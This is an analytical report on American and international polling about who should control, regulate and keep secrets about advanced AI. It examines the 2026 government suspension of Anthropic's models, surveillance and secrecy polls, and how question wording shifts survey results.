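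The administration feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into bypassing their safeguards. Amazon had reported such a vulnerability, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics, and that the technique, as the company understood it, had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. But the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

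In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models were back the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

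Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults two questions about who should judge AI safety. It lists its interview dates as June 18 and 19, when both models were still unavailable. (Verasight's summary gives June 29 as the end date, but that is the day it published the results.)

The first question, about the dispute itself, asked whom people trusted more to judge the model's safety, if they had to choose. Thirty percent chose the US government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The second was about disputes between the government and AI companies in general. Forty-nine percent said the government "should generally have the final say, even if AI companies disagree", and 35 percent were not sure. Only 15 percent said the companies should, "since they understand the technology better than regulators", although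 theirs was the only option that came with an argument in its favor.

Among people who chose a side, 68 percent backed the government on the trust question and 77 percent on the authority question. But 56 percent of respondents chose neither side on trust, and 35 percent chose neither on authority.

The same people answered both questions. At most 30 percent of them can have chosen the government both times, so at least 19 percent (49 − 30) wanted it to have the final say without saying that they trusted it more than Anthropic to judge the model. A person may think that an elected government should settle disputes about public safety, as courts and regulators do, without knowing whether it was right about Fable. The 49 percent therefore did not necessarily approve of the June order, and many of them could agree with Anthropic that the government should have the power to block releases but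 had used it badly.

### Why opinion seemed to change sides

In the March poll for The Economist, the companies led the military by 19 points. In June, AI companies trailed the government by 34 points on Verasight's question about authority. The margin of error on this 53-point swing is only about ±7 points, so chance can't explain it. Differences between the samples are also an unlikely cause, because the companies' lead varied by no more than 9 points across the February and March polls, which covered adults, adult citizens and registered voters from three firms' panels. Anthropic's reputation could have fallen between March and June, but a fall of that size would be extraordinary.

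Party loyalty explains the Republicans' answers well. They backed a Republican administration against Anthropic in March, and in June 52 percent of them said the government should have the final say. They also trusted the government over Anthropic, by 38 percent to 9.

Opposition to Trump doesn't easily explain Democrats' views, because it should have led them to back the companies both times. In March, 64 percent wanted companies to be able to restrict the military, but in June, 53 percent gave the government the final say on safety, according to Verasight. If both polls represent Democrats accurately and their views didn't change in between, at least 17 percent of Democrats held both opinions (64 + 53 − 100). Among the public as a whole, 44 percent backed the companies in March and 49 percent backed the government in June. Those figures add up to less than 100, so the two groups could in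 principle be entirely different people.

Young adults show the same pattern as Democrats and don't seem to be consistently for or against the government. In Quinnipiac's poll, Gen Z opposed the military using AI to select targets by 69 percent to 24, the widest margin of any generation. In Verasight's poll, 58 percent of people aged 18 to 29, almost exactly the same generation, said the government should have the final say on safety, the highest share of any age group.

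Wording probably explains part of the swing. The March wording named "the U.S. military" or Hegseth as the government's side, while the June wording said only "the government". Democrats strongly distrust the Defense Department, so a Democrat could reject its demands and still want a civilian regulator to rule on safety. Verasight's general question mentioned neither Trump nor the Commerce Department. Naming a politician can change answers, as naming Sanders did among Republicans in the same survey's question about AI companies' stock. Fewer Democrats would probably have supported a version that gave "the Trump administration" the final say.

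The two disputes also concerned different decisions, in March whether the military could use a product and in June whether a product was safe enough to sell. Someone who wants a check on whoever is about to act would back the company in March and the government in June, without trusting either very much.

There is some evidence that people want such a check. In ITIF's survey, the most trusted judge on AI decisions was an independent scientific or ethics board, chosen by 22 percent. The military and the AI companies were each chosen by 14 percent, and a quarter of respondents weren't sure. Verasight found that 43 percent thought AI companies' proposals for regulating their industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. In Quinnipiac's poll, 5 percent said that the people and organizations leading AI development represent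 their interests. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) similarly describes the Pentagon dispute as a sign that the social contract between AI companies, the government and the public is fraying.

This explanation is weak because it depends on who counts as "about to act". By June 12 Anthropic had already released Fable to the public, and the government was the one acting, by forcing it off the market. If people wanted a check on that action, they would presumably have backed Anthropic.

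A simpler explanation is that people back whichever side is more cautious about AI. The March poll for The Economist supports this. Among people who expected AI to have mostly negative effects on society, 52 percent wanted companies to be able to restrict military use and 18 percent wanted the military to decide. Among those who expected mostly positive effects, 40 percent sided with companies and 45 percent with the military. People pessimistic about AI had good reason to support Anthropic's restrictions in March and the government's in June.

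The available polls can't show whether people wanted a check on power or more caution, because both times the side trying to restrain the other was also the more cautious one. A pollster could test this by asking about a case where the two conflict, such as the government ordering a company to withdraw a model that independent testers have found safe. People who mainly want caution would tend to back the government, while people who want a check on power would tend to back the company.

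Voters who want caution might accept a government-run AGI project if they believed the government would be more careful than the companies, but those who want a check would have a more basic objection, because the government and the developer would be the same institution. In both disputes of 2026, the two were separate and either could resist the other.

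## How much secrecy does the public accept?

Most Americans think the intelligence agencies could tell the public more without becoming less effective, and 89 percent want AI companies to publish the results of their safety tests. Seven in ten also want those companies to protect their systems from foreign governments. A company can do both by publishing its test results and securing the model. A classified AGI project would make that harder, because the government would keep information from Americans to keep it from China. Limited searches for polls about a "Manhattan Project" for AI and about agencies building AI in secret found no question on whether people would accept this secrecy.

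### Details, purpose and existence

A government can hide a project's technical details, its purpose or its existence. Today the United States mostly hides the technical details of its nuclear weapons work. Anyone can learn which laboratories design warheads, and Congress votes on their budgets, but the designs are secret. During the Manhattan Project, the government also hid the project's purpose and existence. People in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, could see the Army building enormous plants, but most of the workers inside didn't know they were making uranium for a bomb, and most Americans elsewhere had never heard of Oak Ridge.

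Citizens who know a project's purpose but not its details can still object to its goal or its cost. If they know only that the Energy Department is building a very large data center, they can object to its electricity use but not to an AGI program inside it. If the data center is also secret, they can't object to any of it.

In AI, "technical details" include training methods, the results of safety tests, and a model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief would want to copy. A voter may be content never to see the weights but still want to know if a model deceived its testers.

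Pollsters can ask about hiding the details of an announced government project, but they can't ask about a specific hidden project without revealing it. A question about hiding a project's existence therefore has to be general, such as "Should the government ever be allowed to build advanced AI without telling the public?"

For the same reason, no pollster could ask Americans about the Manhattan Project while it was running. After the government revealed the bomb in August 1945, polls found that most Americans wanted the United States to keep the secret of making it rather than share it with other countries. These respondents supported hiding technical details from foreigners, but they already knew that the bomb existed, what it was for, and that the project had succeeded. Congress also considered in public who should control atomic energy, and in 1946 it gave the job to a civilian commission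 instead of the Army and kept information about weapons secret by law. The postwar polls are therefore a reasonable guide to how people might feel about guarding the designs of a publicly known AGI project, but they offer little evidence about how people would feel about hiding the project itself.

### What the intelligence agencies tell the public

The best recent evidence on government secrecy in general comes from the University of Texas surveys. In July 2024, 65 percent of adults said the intelligence agencies could share more information with the public without compromising their effectiveness, according to Slick and colleagues. Eighty percent of Gen Z said so, compared with 56 percent of baby boomers. Democrats (67 percent) and Republicans (61 percent) differed less than they do on most other questions about the agencies, although the gap was wider in 2021 and 2022.

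The question did not specify what the agencies would share, so one respondent might have been thinking of budgets and another of operations from the 1960s. Since the agencies' existence and general purpose are public, the answers mostly concern details.

The condition in the question limits the result further. The question measures whether people think more openness would be harmless, and a person can think so without caring much about openness. Defenders of a classified AGI project would argue that openness would do great harm, because China would copy whatever the project disclosed. The 65 percent were not asked what they would want in that case. Some would presumably accept secrecy, and others would doubt the agencies' claim about the harm.

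Some people also doubt that the agencies can keep secrets from foreign governments. In the same survey, 63 percent thought the agencies were effective at protecting sensitive defense information from those governments, 20 points below their rating for preventing terrorist attacks. Someone who doubts that a secret will be kept has less reason to accept the loss of public information.

The Texas project began partly to test whether greater openness gives intelligence agencies more democratic legitimacy, as Busby and Slick explain in *Glasnost for US Intelligence*. After six years of surveys, Slick and colleagues concluded that the agencies' transparency efforts had not overcome widespread concern about privacy and civil liberties. The surveys aren't a fair test of openness, though. Few people get their information about intelligence from official sources, so many may never have noticed the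 efforts. The agencies also choose what to release, and a selection of their own documents won't do much to reassure someone who suspects them of hiding abuses.

Outside overseers could in principle see what the public can't, but Americans disagree about who should do the job, and their answers change with the presidency. After Biden took office in 2021, more Democrats and fewer Republicans named the president as responsible for monitoring the agencies.

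Polls on whether the government as a whole withholds too much are older. The Associated Press' *Polls* (2015) describes two of them. In one, 64 percent thought the federal government was somewhat or very secretive. Eight in ten believed that effective democracy needs open government, but the public also thought the government should keep some information private, particularly if necessary to fight terrorism. This pattern could plausibly hold today, but the numbers are too old to rely on, and thinking the government is secretive is not quite the same as thinking it classifies too much.

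Voters can also object when officials are careless with secrets. In July 2025, 67 percent opposed Defense Secretary Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss classified information, according to National Security Action's *American Public Opinion on Trump's Handling of National Security* (2025). National Security Action is an advocacy group. Its question also named an official whom most Democrats already disliked, so some of the 67 percent were surely judging Hegseth more than the importance of keeping secrets.

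### Surveillance powers and Section 702

Surveillance gives the public some experience with programs whose purpose is public but whose details are secret. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. In the process, they also collect those foreigners' messages with Americans. The law is public, and Congress has to renew it every few years, but the agencies keep the names of their targets and the messages they collect secret.

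Two surveys from 2023, when Congress was preparing to decide whether to renew the Section 702 surveillance program, suggest opposite conclusions about it. *What U.S. Voters Think of Renewing a Key Government Surveillance Tool* (Koelling, 2024) describes a Morning Consult survey from that October. Only 34 percent of voters had recently heard at least "some" about Section 702, including 11 percent who had heard "a lot". After reading a brief explanation, a majority supported renewing it. Voters who had already heard something about the program were more likely to be in favor.

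The other survey found less support. In March 2023, AP-NORC (2023) asked 1,081 adults from a probability panel about several kinds of surveillance in response to threats against the United States. Twenty-eight percent favored letting the government listen without a warrant to calls made outside the country, and 44 percent opposed it. PBS's *Democrats and Republicans are skeptical of U.S. espionage, says AP-NORC poll* notes that Section 702 authorizes several of the practices in the poll.

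Wording explains much of this difference. AP-NORC repeated the phrase "without a warrant" in every item and let people answer "neither favor nor oppose", which 28 percent did for foreign calls. Morning Consult explained the program first and then asked about renewing a law already in force. Supporters of renewal mostly said the program had helped catch terrorists and keep America safe. Similarly, an official who wanted public backing for a secret AI project would describe its benefits, while an opponent would describe its methods, and both could honestly report a poll that agreed with them.

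AP-NORC has asked some of these questions since 2011, and support has fallen for every practice.

| Surveillance without a warrant | Favor, 2011 | Favor, 2023 | Oppose, 2011 | Oppose, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made outside the US | 49% | 28% | 34% | 44% |
| Emails between people outside the US | 47% | 28% | 30% | 43% |
| Internet searches, including by US citizens | 48% | 30% | 37% | 48% |
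| Emails sent in the US | 30% | 16% | 55% | 62% |
| Calls made in the US | 23% | 13% | 65% | 67% |

Part of the fall in support is probably due to a change of method. AP-NORC interviewed people by telephone in 2011 and 2013, but 93 percent of the 2023 respondents answered on the web, where they could see the "neither" option. Opposition to monitoring calls within the US rose by only 2 points in twelve years, while the neutral share rose from 11 to 19 percent. Almost all of the change in support came between 2013 and 2021, when the method changed. But opposition to reading foreigners' emails rose by 13 points, even though more people were neutral. A more visible neutral option is unlikely to explain that rise, so opinion probably did turn somewhat against foreign surveillance.

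The same poll asked more broadly whether protecting the country from terrorism sometimes requires giving up some rights and freedoms. Forty-eight percent said it sometimes does, down from 54 percent in 2021 and 64 percent in 2011, and 50 percent said it never does. The 6-point drop since 2021 is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about 5 points. According to AP-NORC's *The public is divided on whether sacrificing some rights is needed* (2023), Democrats were more likely to say "sometimes" (55 percent) than Republicans (44 percent) or independents (42 percent), which fits the usual pattern when a Democrat is president.

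These questions measure whether people accept a practice after being told about it, and none of them mentions secrecy. Koelling reports that far more voters had heard about abuses of surveillance powers than about Section 702 itself. Officials had searched its database for people connected with the January 6 riot and with Black Lives Matter protests. Voters knew about the abuses because the details had become public. If the government had hidden them, support for the program might well have been higher, but that would not have been a sign of acceptance.

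### Leaks and the fight over renewal in 2026

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a government contractor, gave journalists information about how US agencies collect intelligence. When AP-NORC asked about the leak ten years later, 30 percent of adults supported what he did, 23 percent opposed it and 46 percent had no opinion. The margin of error on the 7-point gap is about ±6 points, so supporters probably outnumber opponents, but not by much. Opinion did not differ by party, but younger adults were more supportive. This question is closer to the subject of secrecy than the surveillance questions are, because Snowden exposed whole programs that most Americans had never heard of.

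Few Texas respondents wanted journalists to be the agencies' main monitors, so some of Snowden's supporters may have preferred that Congress uncover the programs first. Nearly half the public had no opinion of his leaks, the most famous exposure of secret programs in decades, so pollsters should expect many people to have no real opinion about a hypothetical secret AI project.

In April 2023, weeks after the main AP-NORC survey, authorities arrested a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard over a newer leak of classified military documents, some about the war in Ukraine. In May, AP-NORC repeated its question about confidence in the people running the intelligence agencies and found no significant change.

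Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, but only until April 2026 (Brookings, *A key intelligence law expires in April*). Data for Progress (2026) surveyed 1,251 likely voters from web panels between March 6 and 8. Demand Progress' *Speaker Johnson's FISA Vote Next Week Defies GOP Voters* (2026) reports that 12 percent wanted Congress to renew the law without reforms, 37 percent wanted it renewed only with significant reforms, and 37 percent did not want it renewed at all. Demand Progress campaigns for those reforms, which would mainly stop the government from buying personal data from brokers without a court order.

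Demand Progress is right that very few voters wanted to renew the program without changes, but 49 percent would have renewed it in some form and 37 percent would have ended it. People who liked the program but not its abuses could choose renewal with changes, whereas a question with only "renew" and "don't renew" would have forced them to pick one. Support also depends on which party holds power. In 2023, under Biden, Morning Consult found Democrats more favorable to renewal than Republicans. By March 2026, under Trump, 46 percent of Democrats wanted no renewal at all, according to Demand Progress (2026).

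Congress also struggled with the middle option. By June, Section 702 was on a 45-day extension after several attempts to renew it without reforms had failed, according to EPIC's *702 Bipartisan Coalition Letter* (2026), from a group of civil liberties organizations. Voters, campaigners and legislators could fight over Section 702 because they knew it existed, whereas people outside the government would have no chance to contest the renewal of a project kept entirely secret.

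### What people want AI companies to disclose or protect

Americans support openness about AI even more strongly than openness about intelligence work. In Verasight's June 2026 survey, 89 percent agreed that AI companies should have to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, including 90 percent of Democrats and 88 percent of Republicans. The same share wanted independent third parties to review those systems, so at least 78 percent favored both (89 + 89 − 100).

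Shares that high usually mean that the question gave respondents no reason to disagree. A real reason in this case is that tests of whether a model can hack into computer networks or help someone build a biological weapon produce information that criminals could use. Because of that concern, the government classified its own process for measuring models' hacking ability. Most of Verasight's respondents had probably not considered such tests, and some would make an exception for them.

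Support was lower but still clear in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, which gave voters arguments on both sides. One question described the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that would override non-disclosure agreements and protect employees of AI companies who report safety risks or legal violations to the government. Voters also read opponents' objection that employees could leak proprietary information "under the guise of safety concerns". Sixty-nine percent supported the bill and 14 percent opposed it, with almost no difference between the parties.

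Seventy percent wanted to require companies with powerful models to adopt strong cybersecurity to keep foreign governments from stealing the technology. Asked for their priority in AI policy, 71 percent chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, and 17 percent chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. The 71 percent may overstate support for the first option, because it combines two goals and few people would want to appear to side with America's enemies.

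| Item, June 2026 | In favor | Who would get the information |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight: publish safety test results | 89% | Everyone |
| Verasight: independent review of models | 89% | Outside experts |
| AI Policy Institute: protect whistleblowers | 69% | The government |
| AI Policy Institute: protect models from theft | 70% | Not foreign governments |

The AI Policy Institute's question on theft is the only one of the four on which respondents favored secrecy, and it concerns technical details. At least 39 percent of the voters the institute polled supported both of its proposals (69 + 70 − 100). The two positions are consistent, since a voter can want to keep a model from China and also want engineers to be able to warn the U.S. government that it is dangerous.

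In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, half said that AI was moving too fast. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that voters in both parties want the public to decide how AI develops, "not billionaires in Silicon Valley". If the question named billionaires, as Gold's summary does, it gave voters an unpopular alternative. According to Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, the poll's sponsor was a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician and frequent target of the AI industry, who thinks the political debate over AI is still wide open.

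A majority that sincerely wants the public to decide AI's future should object to a project with a hidden purpose, because people can't decide the future of something they don't know about. But when the same voters were asked which issues they cared about, AI came last of 13. They may sincerely want a say in AI, but not strongly enough to demand information about a secret program.

### From companies to the government

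All of these AI questions are about private companies, and none of the AI Policy Institute's 35 mentions a classified or government-run project. People might hold a government laboratory to the same standard as a company, or to a stricter one, since taxpayers would be paying for it. They might also be more lenient, because many Americans expect the government to keep military secrets, while a company that hides its test results looks as if it is protecting its profits.

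The whistleblower bill shows how much a change from private to government ownership matters. An employee who finds a dangerous model at a private company can report it to the government, which has no stake in hiding it. In a government project, she would be reporting to the institution that runs the project, perhaps to its inspector general or to a congressional committee with clearances. If she went to a newspaper, she could be imprisoned. The split over Snowden suggests that many of the 69 percent who support protecting her at a company might hesitate to protect someone in his position.

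Verasight could easily have tested whether people expect less openness from the government than from AI companies. It had already split its sample at random to measure the effect of naming Bernie Sanders. It could also have asked one half whether "AI companies" should publish their safety tests and the other half whether "government laboratories building AI" should. With about 600 effective respondents in each half, the survey would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in support of about 6 points from 89 percent. A smaller drop would mean that people want nearly the same openness from both, while a large one would be the first direct evidence that they would let a state AI project keep its failures secret.

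## What do people outside the United States say?

People in most countries want their governments to regulate AI, and in a typical country a small majority trusts its own nation to do it well. Far fewer trust the United States to do so. Pollsters have asked people abroad much more about rules than about state ownership or operation of advanced AI, and a limited search found no surveys about an AGI controlled by the US government. Foreign opinion matters because such a project would affect people everywhere, and almost no one abroad can vote in American elections.

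### Rules in Western countries

In a 2026 YouGov research paper, English, Posthofen and colleagues report surveys of almost 25,000 people in 12 countries, mostly conducted in late 2025. Respondents chose between effective government regulation, even if it slowed AI down, and free development, even if that left the industry less regulated. A majority in every country chose regulation.

People outside the US were also asked whether their own authorities should enforce rules on big technology companies at the risk of annoying President Trump, or ease off to improve relations with him.

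| Country | Regulate AI | Develop it freely | Enforce Big Tech rules | Ease off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 78% | 8% | 75% | 9% |
| Australia | 76% | 10% | 74% | 11% |
| Spain | 73% | 16% | 65% | 18% |
| United States | 71% | 14% | – | – |
| Germany | 59% | 19% | 64% | 11% |
| Romania | 55% | 20% | 43% | 29% |

Dislike of AI doesn't explain the support for regulation. Spaniards felt more positive about AI than people in any other country in the paper, and 73 percent of them still chose regulation. The question's wording raised support somewhat, since "less regulated" is a mild drawback and the question mentioned no foreign rival. English and colleagues think Trump's unpopularity partly explains the result on Big Tech.

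British opinion seems steady. YouGov (2026) asked 4,668 British adults a question about AI development on February 19, and the answers split 79, 8 and 13 percent. The first two figures nearly match the paper's 78 and 8 percent, so YouGov probably asked the same question and the 13 percent were probably unsure.

### Public ownership in Britain

A limited search found no British poll on nationalizing AI companies, and the closest evidence is about other industries. ISPreview's *YouGov Find Limited Support for Nationalisation of UK Broadband and Phone* (2026) reports a survey from late May in which 82 percent wanted the public sector to run water companies and 70 percent wanted it to run energy companies. Only 38 percent wanted it to run internet and phone providers, while 47 percent preferred private ones. The internet and phone result is probably the better guide to how Britons would react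 to a state-run AI company, because AI companies compete for customers as phone companies do, whereas households can't choose their water supplier. This is still only an analogy, and Britons might answer differently about a system with military uses.

Support is much higher for testing and regulation. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group, in which 82 percent of 2,344 adults supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. TechRound reports polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 89 percent wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers and 84 percent feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. If both figures describe the same sample, at least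 73 percent held both views (89 + 84 − 100). A national AI project would probably be such a partnership, so many people who want a strong regulator could oppose it.

British trust in the state also depends on what it does with the technology. In a 2025–26 survey by DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, 72 percent of respondents were comfortable with the government using data to find patterns and trends, compared with 54 percent for businesses. But NatCen, a research organization, found that the share of people concerned about AI assessing eligibility for welfare rose from 44 percent in 2022–23 to 59 percent in 2024–25.

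Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* asked 2,774 British adults to weigh safety against economic opportunity on six subjects, including "digital sovereignty", which usually means keeping data and computing under national control. Respondents favoured safety on all six, by ratios of between three to one and seven to one. Sovereignty could equally mean a law about where companies store data or a government laboratory, so the result shows little about whether people want the state to run AI development.

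### Trust in one's own country

The best evidence on trust in different states is Pew's survey of 25 countries, reported in *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). In spring 2025, Pew asked respondents how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the US and China "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The table covers 13 of the countries and shows the share of respondents with "a lot" or "some" trust. The median is for all 25 countries.

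| Where people live | Own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| Australia | 65% | 59% | 30% | 15% |
| Canada | 64% | 57% | 33% | 17% |
| Turkey | 60% | 36% | 23% | 32% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% |
| South Korea | 55% | 53% | 58% | 21% |
| France | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% |
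| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |

In India, 89 percent of people trusted their country to regulate AI, but only 46 percent said they had heard or read even a little about it. At least 43 percent (89 − 46) therefore trusted their country to regulate AI without saying they had heard of it before reaching the questionnaire's one-sentence description. Most of these people were presumably expressing faith in India or its government rather than an opinion about AI policy.

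The ranking of countries also differs between polls. In the same spring, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the results, with the US last at 31 percent and Singapore first at 81 percent. Ipsos put Argentina (61 percent) above Hungary (33 percent), but Pew put Hungary (56 percent) above Argentina (33 percent).

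Ipsos asked about trust in the government and Pew about trust in the country, which could explain why Hungary scored lower with Ipsos but not why Argentina scored higher. Ipsos may have reached more Argentines who like AI, because it interviews people online while Pew interviewed Argentines in person. That can't fully explain Argentina's higher score, because only 47 percent of Argentines in Pew's survey who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it. Small differences between countries in either survey deserve little weight.

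### Does support for state control follow trust in government?

Confidence that a state will regulate AI well follows general political trust. Poushter and colleagues found that in most countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. Trust in foreign powers follows a similar pattern. In Turkey, 57 percent of people with a favorable view of the US trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavorable view.

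*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Among people in the same country, those who trusted their government were no more likely to agree than those who distrusted it. Political ideology made no difference either. People who thought AI was risky, and people who knew more about it, were more supportive of regulation.

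This differs from the 2023 American survey that Bullock and colleagues analyzed, in which trust in the government was associated with support for restrictions. The difference could arise because the statement "AI requires regulation" doesn't specify who would regulate, so someone who distrusts the government can agree while having an independent body in mind. For the same reason, the result doesn't show whether distrustful people would let the state build AI.

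Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment to test who people think should regulate AI. They showed people pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, gave authority to either the government or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because the features varied independently, how often people chose proposals with a given feature shows how much that feature mattered to them.

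People preferred AI rules that put safety ahead of innovation by 12 points, or about 56 percent to 44. They preferred that government rather than companies enforce the rules by only about 3 points, or roughly 51.5 percent to 48.5. Only people in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government. Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. Across the whole sample, people favored government authority over AI in policing and warfare, where the state already has the main role, but not in the workplace.

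### China, and answers where criticism is risky

Pew's survey did not include China, but Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 2,036 adults there. Support for regulating AI was among the highest of the seven countries in their study. Chinese respondents also preferred government authority to company authority and national rules to international ones. They leaned toward safety over innovation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

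These preferences match Chinese policy, in which the state leads AI development under central political control. Respondents may sincerely agree with that policy, but some may choose whatever sounds loyal because they fear that officials could learn their answers, even if the researchers promise anonymity. Others may never have encountered an argument for a different arrangement, so their answers, though honest, are weaker evidence of what they would want after a free debate. A company's authority also means something different in a country where the state can direct the company.

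A conjoint experiment gives respondents some protection because they don't have to criticize the government. Someone who picks a company-led proposal may have liked its emphasis on safety. Direct questions about trust in the government don't offer this protection. If fear makes nearly everyone in a country claim high trust, the answers no longer distinguish the government's supporters from its opponents, which would hide any link between trust and support for regulation there.

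Researchers can reduce the risk to respondents with a list experiment. A random half of the sample sees four harmless statements, and the other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government to control powerful AI." Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.7, about 60 percent agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has revealed a view. A much higher figure from a direct question would suggest self-censorship.

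Chinese respondents' support for state uses of AI depends on the use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) used an Ipsos survey from January 2026 to ask 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and Taiwan, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine. In China, though, objecting to a hypothetical weapon is safer than objecting to the government.

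In the same survey, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues expected. The researchers suggest that some people see military AI as dangerous but necessary. If so, people who fear AI don't necessarily want the state to stay away from it. This attitude would help build support for a national project in any country.

People may also answer cautiously in countries with elected governments. Turkey has prosecuted people for insulting its president, and Pew interviewed people there face to face. The question named Turkey rather than its president, so some of the 60 percent who expressed trust may have wanted to avoid criticizing their country in front of a stranger.

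### An American project seen from abroad

If AGI is as decisive as Aschenbrenner expects, an American project would change the position of every other country. The June order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models was a small example of this. Americans who dislike such an order can vote against the administration that issued it, but people abroad can only press their own governments to object.

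Pew's question about trust in the US is the closest available measure of how people abroad might react. Across the 25 countries, a median of 37 percent trusted the US to regulate AI effectively and 48 percent did not. Distrust was 67 percent in Australia, 56 percent in Canada and 48 percent in the UK, which are among America's closest intelligence partners and the countries most likely to be invited into a secret project. Majorities trusted the US in Israel, South Korea, India, Hungary, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

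Some of this distrust would probably change with the president. Pew interviewed people abroad between January and April 2025, as Trump began his second term, and in 15 countries people on the political right trusted the US more than people on the left did. In Australia, 53 percent of people on the right trusted the US, compared with 15 percent on the left. Someone who distrusts the US might still prefer an American AGI to a Chinese one. Of the 24 foreign countries, 17 trusted the US more than China, six trusted China more, and Nigerians trusted both equally. Several of these gaps are too small to mean much, but in Mexico 38 percent trusted China and 24 percent trusted the US.

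People abroad seem less wary of American AI products than of the American state. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a 2026 Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which 19 percent of non-Americans distrusted American models. Most of those who distrusted them used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. Respondents trusted their own country's models most, followed by Japan's and then America's, and more than three quarters thought it important to keep their data at home. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so they can't show that a government takeover would lower foreign trust. But they suggest that many people already depend on American systems that the US government could withdraw.

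In an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international to national regulation, while Americans had no clear preference. The overall preference for international rules was small, about 3 points, but it was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI in policing or the workplace. RAND's American respondents, however, ranked a multinational partnership above their own government as an operator of advanced AI. A poll about a US-controlled AGI could also offer an international alternative.

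## How much do the answers depend on who asks and how?

A pollster can move answers about AI by 20 to 40 points without changing the policy being asked about. In June 2026, 63 percent of likely voters chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the only alternative was no regulation, but 21 percent chose the same ban when the alternative was mandatory safety rules. General support for regulating AI is much steadier, and polls by advocacy groups, universities and polling firms have found majorities in favor. Findings about government ownership or operation of AI are less reliable, because each comes from only one or two questions and many respondents knew little about the subject.

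### The same policy against different alternatives

The ban result comes from the AI Policy Institute, whose June poll also used eight questions to measure support for federal oversight of advanced AI. Five were forced choices, and three asked whether people supported or opposed a single proposal.

| Question | For oversight | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Choice: mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
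| Choice: government focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Choice: formal review, like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Choice: required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Choice: government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose: mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Support or oppose: a formal review before release | 65% | 19% |
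| Support or oppose: federal testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

The questions describe different policies, so wording doesn't explain all of the 19-point range. For example, 71 percent supported a bill requiring companies to run safety tests, while 59 percent supported letting government experts do the testing. Democrats' distrust of the Trump administration probably explains some of the drop. Even so, the least popular form of oversight was one in which officials did the work themselves.

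The question about the ban gives a cleaner comparison, because the AI Policy Institute described the ban in almost identical words both times. It would be illegal to build more powerful systems "for the time being", until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but they preferred mandatory guardrails to the ban by 66 to 21. A journalist could therefore accurately cite the same poll as showing that most voters want to ban more powerful AI or that most voters reject a ban.

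Voters can answer this way and still be consistent. A forced choice between two policies shows how many people prefer one to the other, but not whether they like either one or how they would compare the winner with a third. Someone who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban over no regulation but reject it when the alternative is guardrails. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 42 percent (63 − 21) chose the ban only when guardrails were not available.

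Answers about local data centers show the same effect. When the alternative to a ban was a data center with no AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban and 21 percent chose to allow the data center. When the alternative came with guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38 percent, and 47 percent would allow the data center.

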